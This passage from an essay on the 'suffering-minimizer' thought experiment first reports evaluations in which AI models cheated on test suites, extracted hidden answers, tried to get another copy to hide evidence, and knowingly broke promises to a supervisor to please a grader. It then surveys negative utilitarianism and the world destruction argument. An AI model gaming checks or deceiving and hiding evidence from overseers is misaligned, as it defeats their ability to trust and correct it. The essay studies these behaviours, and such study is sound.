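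One question accidentally resembles the suffering-minimizer example. It describes Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, preparing a nuclear strike against humanity out of an "imperative to preserve life on this planet". In the film, Skynet strikes because it sees people as a threat to itself, but the language model that wrote the question got the plot wrong and gave Skynet a benevolent motive. With the ethical rules in its prompt, Google's Gemini rejected the launch and accepted all six alternatives, including asking human experts to check the conclusion. On a question about the paperclip maximizer, Gemini also accepted halting production and asking the creators for clarification.

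These results count against the idea that a language model would misread a humane instruction. They are weaker evidence that it would care, since Armstrong and Bensinger would also expect a capable machine to recognize the acceptable answer. The good behaviour was fragile too, because under an adversarial prompt, agreement with people fell to 23.3% without the list of rules, though it stayed at 92.3% when the list was included.

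Tests that give models work to do are less reassuring. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a secret test suite. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

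The cheating was common enough to make the main measurement unusable. METR estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a human. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so some cases may reflect unclear instructions. But confusion is a poor explanation for the concealment METR also noted. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, which would make little sense unless it could predict that people would object.

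Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whose wishes a model acts on. They studied *reward-seeking*, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. Graders usually reward what developers want, so a reward-seeking model and an obedient one normally behave alike. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what the models believed.

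They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted and never how an AI behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

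| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. So did a larger set of coding tests about harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. In the coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law, though the increase was clear on only some of the tests. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

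In one transcript, a late version of the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done, but worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word. It decided to make the promise and break it, and described this in its reasoning as "explicit deception". In another, the user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were striking. They show that a model can understand a wish and knowingly act against it, but the percentages are a better guide to how often that happens.

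That refutes the claim that understanding an instruction guarantees following it, but it gives much weaker support to the suffering-minimizer scenario. The rising trend comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI's users never had these versions. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. Neither this experiment nor the tests by METR and by Sermanet and colleagues involved a system with a single fixed goal and the power to achieve it despite everyone's resistance.

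A reward-seeking model told to reduce suffering would also behave differently from a genie, because it would follow neither the wording of the instruction nor its purpose for its own sake. It would leave people alive as long as it predicted that a grader would mark it down for killing them. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, nothing ties such a model's behaviour to what its developers intended.

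## The view that the killing follows from the moral aim

If an AI's builders wanted only to minimize suffering, and the AI shared that purpose, it could kill everyone without having misread its objective, and the objective would have omitted nothing the builders wanted. On this view, the example is an objection to a moral theory, and it would work just as well with a human in place of the AI.

### Popper, Hedenius and Smart

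The theory grew out of remarks by the philosopher Karl Popper, who did not hold it himself. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, whereas someone who is already doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. He proposed replacing the greatest happiness for the greatest number with a more modest demand, "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

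The objection that such views favour destroying the world is slightly older than the source usually cited for it. In *The world destruction argument*, Simon Knutsson (2019) traces it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory, according to which no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

R. N. Smart named the theory and stated the objection in English in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). He imagines a ruler, whom he calls a "benevolent world-exploder", who can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so destroying them would certainly reduce suffering, and on Popper's principle the ruler would have a duty to do it.

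Smart saw a possible defence for Popper, who had put two other principles beside the relief of suffering: tolerate the tolerant, and resist tyranny. A ruler who kills everybody seems to violate both. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if everyone were dead. He also argued that if the principles still conflicted, anyone who took the relief of suffering seriously would let it override the others.

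According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper replied that the conclusion would follow if his principle were a criterion of right action, but that he had offered it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes that reading, quoting Popper's statement that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain", which sounds like more than a rule of thumb. Both texts agree that Popper was not a negative utilitarian.

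### The argument step by step

Negative utilitarianism, in the strict form at issue here, judges acts only by how much suffering they leave. Traditional utilitarianism counts happiness too, and holds that an act is right if and only if it leaves well-being minus suffering at least as great as any alternative would. The world destruction argument against the negative theory runs as follows:

1. If negative utilitarianism is true, an act is right if and only if no alternative would leave less suffering.
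2. Someone could be in a position to kill everyone painlessly.
3. In that position, every alternative would leave more suffering.
4. So if negative utilitarianism is true, killing everyone would be right, and nothing else would be.
5. Killing everyone would be wrong.
6. So negative utilitarianism is false.

Step 2 only needs to be conceivable, since a criterion of right action is supposed to hold in imaginary cases too. Smart supports step 3 by observing that people will suffer if they go on living, much as Russell and Norvig do with their remark about paradise. But this observation only compares killing everyone with leaving everyone alone, while step 3 covers every alternative, including a long campaign against suffering, and everything that happens after the killing. Several of the replies below rely on what the observation leaves out.

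Ord writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even by violent means, because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. Most people want humanity to continue because they see something good in it, but a strict negative utilitarian cannot count that as a reason. Ord adds that, under this theory, the death of one's mother would be about as good as ending all her suffering and letting her live out her life in constant bliss, leaving aside the effects on others.

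Some milder versions of the theory can also imply that an empty world would be better. Ord describes one that uses happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, and it still ranks an empty world above a paradise with one pinprick in it. Another holds that happiness cannot outweigh suffering above some threshold, so what it implies depends on whether the future contains such suffering. A third gives suffering more weight than happiness. If the weighting were ten to one, it would imply that keeping people alive is better as long as the future held more than ten times as much happiness as suffering.

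### The replacement argument

Many philosophers who use the world destruction argument prefer traditional utilitarianism, and Knutsson asks whether the argument gives them any reason to. In 1984 Dale Jamieson described a similar objection to traditional utilitarianism, called the replacement argument. A traditional utilitarian could not object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if they were replaced by equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. If the replacements were happier, the utilitarian would have a duty to do the killing.

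The two theories can disagree in either direction. Suppose the people now alive, and their descendants, would have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and someone could replace them with a larger population:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create the new population | 300 | 50 | 250 |

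The negative utilitarian picks the empty world and the traditional utilitarian picks the replacement. If the only options are replacing people and leaving them alone, the killing is wrong under negative utilitarianism, because it would raise suffering from 20 to 50, but required under traditional utilitarianism.

Knutsson sets out two cases against the negative theory, and each has a counterpart against traditional utilitarianism. The first, *Elimination*, is essentially R. N. Smart's case. Its counterpart is *Suboptimal Earth*, in which replacing everyone with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines would increase total well-being, possibly only slightly. In *Paradise with Suffering*, the world is a paradise with some suffering, perhaps mild and brief, and the negative theory implies that killing everyone in it would be right. In its counterpart, *Suboptimal Paradise*,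 nobody suffers, yet traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone to make way for beings with slightly more well-being. In Knutsson's fifth case, the future holds more suffering than happiness, so traditional utilitarianism also implies that we should bring about an empty world.

A traditional utilitarian might answer that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer possible situations. Knutsson replies that "fewer" means little until someone explains how to count possible situations. He also finds the traditional theory's recommendations harder to accept. People sometimes approve of killing to prevent something worse, as when they put down a badly injured animal, but creating happier beings does not seem a good enough reason to kill. His official conclusion is the more cautious claim that the world destruction argument gives nobody a reason to prefer traditional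 utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism.

That seems right, but it does not help a negative utilitarian against someone who rejects both theories, for instance because they think people have a right not to be killed. The theories also differ in that traditional utilitarianism would justify destroying a paradise only for something it ranks higher, whereas negative utilitarianism would justify doing so to prevent a headache, with nothing put in the paradise's place. Knutsson replies that nothing of positive value would be lost, because he thinks there is no positive well-being. He reports that even at the high points of his life, the main feeling was relief. He accepts that others describe their experience differently and is unsure what more can be said to them.

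### Whether killing everyone would reduce suffering

Other writers accept the theory but deny step 3. Many wild animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so nature may contain an enormous amount of suffering. If humans disappeared, wild animals would have more room and nobody to help them. In *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, Magnus Vinding (2015) argues along these lines that negative utilitarians should not aim for extinction, because humanity has to engage with the world to minimize suffering.

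The philosopher John Watkins suggested in 1963 that killing the animals as well might not be enough, since sentient life could evolve again. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, later answered that a world free of pain for hundreds of millions of years would still be a great gain by the theory's own standard.

The possibility of space settlement complicates the calculation further. As Knutsson notes, surviving humans might relieve suffering on other planets, or at least cause less of it than alien settlers would. But they might also increase suffering by spreading it beyond Earth. Extinction would prevent that, unless a new civilization evolved on Earth and spread into space before the planet became uninhabitable. Knutsson leaves open whether survival or extinction would lead to less suffering, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate this with confidence.

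A less speculative argument is that negative utilitarians do better by cooperating. Almost everyone else wants humanity to survive, and negative utilitarians can achieve more of their goals by working with other people than by threatening them. Vinding, in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, adds that future conflicts are one of the main ways the worst outcomes might happen, so people who want less suffering should generally try to avoid conflict. Knutsson also reports a stranger argument, which assumes a very large universe with many agents that reason alike. If one agent decides to override everybody else's values, that is some evidence that the others will do the same, and many of them will have values it dislikes.

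These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian not to want extinction. They are a weaker defense of the theory, because they make the wrongness of killing everyone depend on facts about animals, aliens and allies. They would also give a superintelligence less reason to hold back than they give a person. It could stay behind to help the animals and stop sentient life from evolving again. If it were powerful enough to kill everyone, it would also hardly need human goodwill. The argument about similar agents elsewhere might still apply, since some of them could be just as powerful.

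### Forbidding the act

Indirect utilitarians accept that the best act is the right one, but they try to rule out the killing in practice. They think people usually do more good by following ordinary moral rules and developing a decent character than by calculating which act is best. The kind of person they recommend would never seriously consider killing everyone.

Knutsson gives several reasons why this does not remove the objection. The criterion still implies that killing everyone would be right if it had the best results, whatever a decent person would do. The most useful character traits also differ from person to person, and it might be best for someone with great power to be willing to kill everyone. And if people should ever stop to calculate the results of their actions, they should do so when the stakes are this high. The problem is plainer with the suffering-minimizer, which has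 no upbringing or moral habits and simply applies the criterion.

A more direct way out is to separate which world is best from what anyone may do to bring it about. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Pro-extinctionists think the state would be better than continued existence, but according to Torres, most of them condemn any process that involves killing or suffering, including the murder of everyone by a superintelligence. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it happens because people choose not to have children. So the killing follows from the aim only if we add the claim that an act is right whenever it leads to the best outcome. A utilitarian accepts that claim, and a machine that only maximizes or minimizes acts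 as if it were true.

Matti Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises the theory itself. He agrees that a version concerned only with suffering would require the end of all sentient life. In his own version, there are two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to rule oneself, and frustrating one is as bad as frustrating the other. If a being can govern itself and accepts the frustration of its needs, nobody else has a duty to step in. Continued existence frustrates people's needs, but humanity on the whole accepts this, so no one has a duty to end human existence. Häyry thinks it would be rational for humanity to die out if everyone freely agreed, but he does not make it a duty even then.

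When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, Häyry's theory defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry instead of adding up the two sides. This matters more than the second need, because an AI that only had to minimize the total frustration of both needs would have the same reason to kill everyone as before. The protection comes from the question about acceptance and the refusal to add up the two sides, and Häyry admits that these take his theory outside standard utilitarianism.

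Karim Akerma's commentary *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"* argues that the revision is unnecessary. People and many animals suffer when they lose control over their lives, as a cow does when someone takes her calf away, so a broad concept of suffering already includes the loss of autonomy. Akerma accepts that, on this view, nobody would be harmed if everyone vanished in an instant without noticing, because nobody would be left to suffer from the loss. He also holds that killing one person in a robbery is worse than instantly abolishing the human race, a result he calls "grotesquely counterintuitive". This result is close to what Smart first objected to, and it suggests that Häyry had a reason to count autonomy separately.

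### Human suffering and all suffering

R. N. Smart's ruler destroys only the human race, and Smart mentions almost in passing that such a ruler would be the saviour of the animals too. The AI version is also usually limited to *human* suffering. Neither the suffering of wild animals nor the chance that sentient life might evolve again in some other form would give an AI with that aim a reason to spare people. Once it was sure that no humans were left and none could return, it would have nothing more to do.

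If the aim is to minimize *all* suffering, killing every human would leave most of the work undone. The AI would also have to end the suffering of wild animals, prevent new sentient species from evolving, look for suffering on other planets and avoid creating digital minds that suffer.

The AI might even keep people as helpers. In the worked example, the 8 billion people in the improved world suffer a total of 0.08 billion units a year. Suppose wild animals suffer 1,000 billion units a year (an invented figure). If human help reduced this by one part in 10,000, it would prevent 0.1 billion units a year, which is more than people suffer, so the AI would do better to keep them alive. But on the wild-animal reply, people would be safe only until the AI could do their work itself or build machines that did it without suffering, and a superintelligence could reach that point.

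The wider aim also gives a negative utilitarian a reason not to build such an AI. Knutsson points out that an advanced AI might spread beyond Earth in pursuit of its goals and create vastly more sentient beings. If its builders had made a mistake, it could cause far more suffering than there would have been without it.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) rules out a mistake by stipulation. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, so people should not have children. In Metzinger's scenario, a superintelligence respects human interests and the values people originally gave it, and everyone recognizes that it is better at moral reasoning than they are. It knows that people value happiness highly. But it discovers that living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance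 of good and bad experience, and that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks. It infers that people implicitly value minimizing suffering even more than happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

According to Metzinger, people cannot see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to go on living. He expects they would immediately declare war on the machine. But he does not describe the machine killing anyone, and he notes that anti-natalists generally want humanity to end its own existence peacefully. He does not offer the scenario as a prediction, and he allows that its empirical premise might be false. The superintelligence might instead change human brains so that life became worth living, though he suspects that even then it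 could not free wild animals from suffering.

In the standard example, people can reject the machine's conclusion because they gave it a bad objective. In Metzinger's scenario, they have already agreed that the machine reasons better than they do about their own values, so they have to decide whether to accept its conclusion.

Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, doubts that anyone could set up the AI without settling much of the question beforehand. "Ethics" is not precise enough to program, and people may not all mean the same thing by it. If the AI learned values from what people actually choose, it could never conclude that their attachment to life was a bias. If it worked out what they would want after better reasoning, its designers would have to choose among many ways of resolving people's inconsistencies. They would therefore have to decide before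 turning it on whether to let it question the preference for staying alive. Gloor can imagine people accepting the verdict if the AI persuaded them by honest argument, but if it could not, they might reasonably blame the set-up.

Gloor thinks there are many reasons to give suffering priority over happiness, but he does not want anything like a suffering-minimizer. He recommends a compromise that people with very different values could support, and that would involve comparatively little suffering and include safeguards against catastrophic failure. He thinks it would be extremely uncooperative for those who care most about suffering to object if some people's idea of utopia includes rock climbing, with its sore muscles and moments of fear.

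Metzinger's stipulation also helps to show when the suffering-minimizer's result is perverse in Bostrom's sense, which depends on what its programmers intended. Imagine two programmers who write the same formula for total suffering. One also wants people to live, but took this so much for granted that she never wrote it down. An empty world defeats her purpose, and she could have prevented it with a better specification. The other is a consistent negative utilitarian who has considered an empty world and accepts that it would be best. If the AI has its facts right, it has done what he wanted, and anyone who objects has to argue with his morality because his code contains no error. He would still object to the machine in Russell and Norvig's textbook, because it counts only human suffering and would do nothing for animals.
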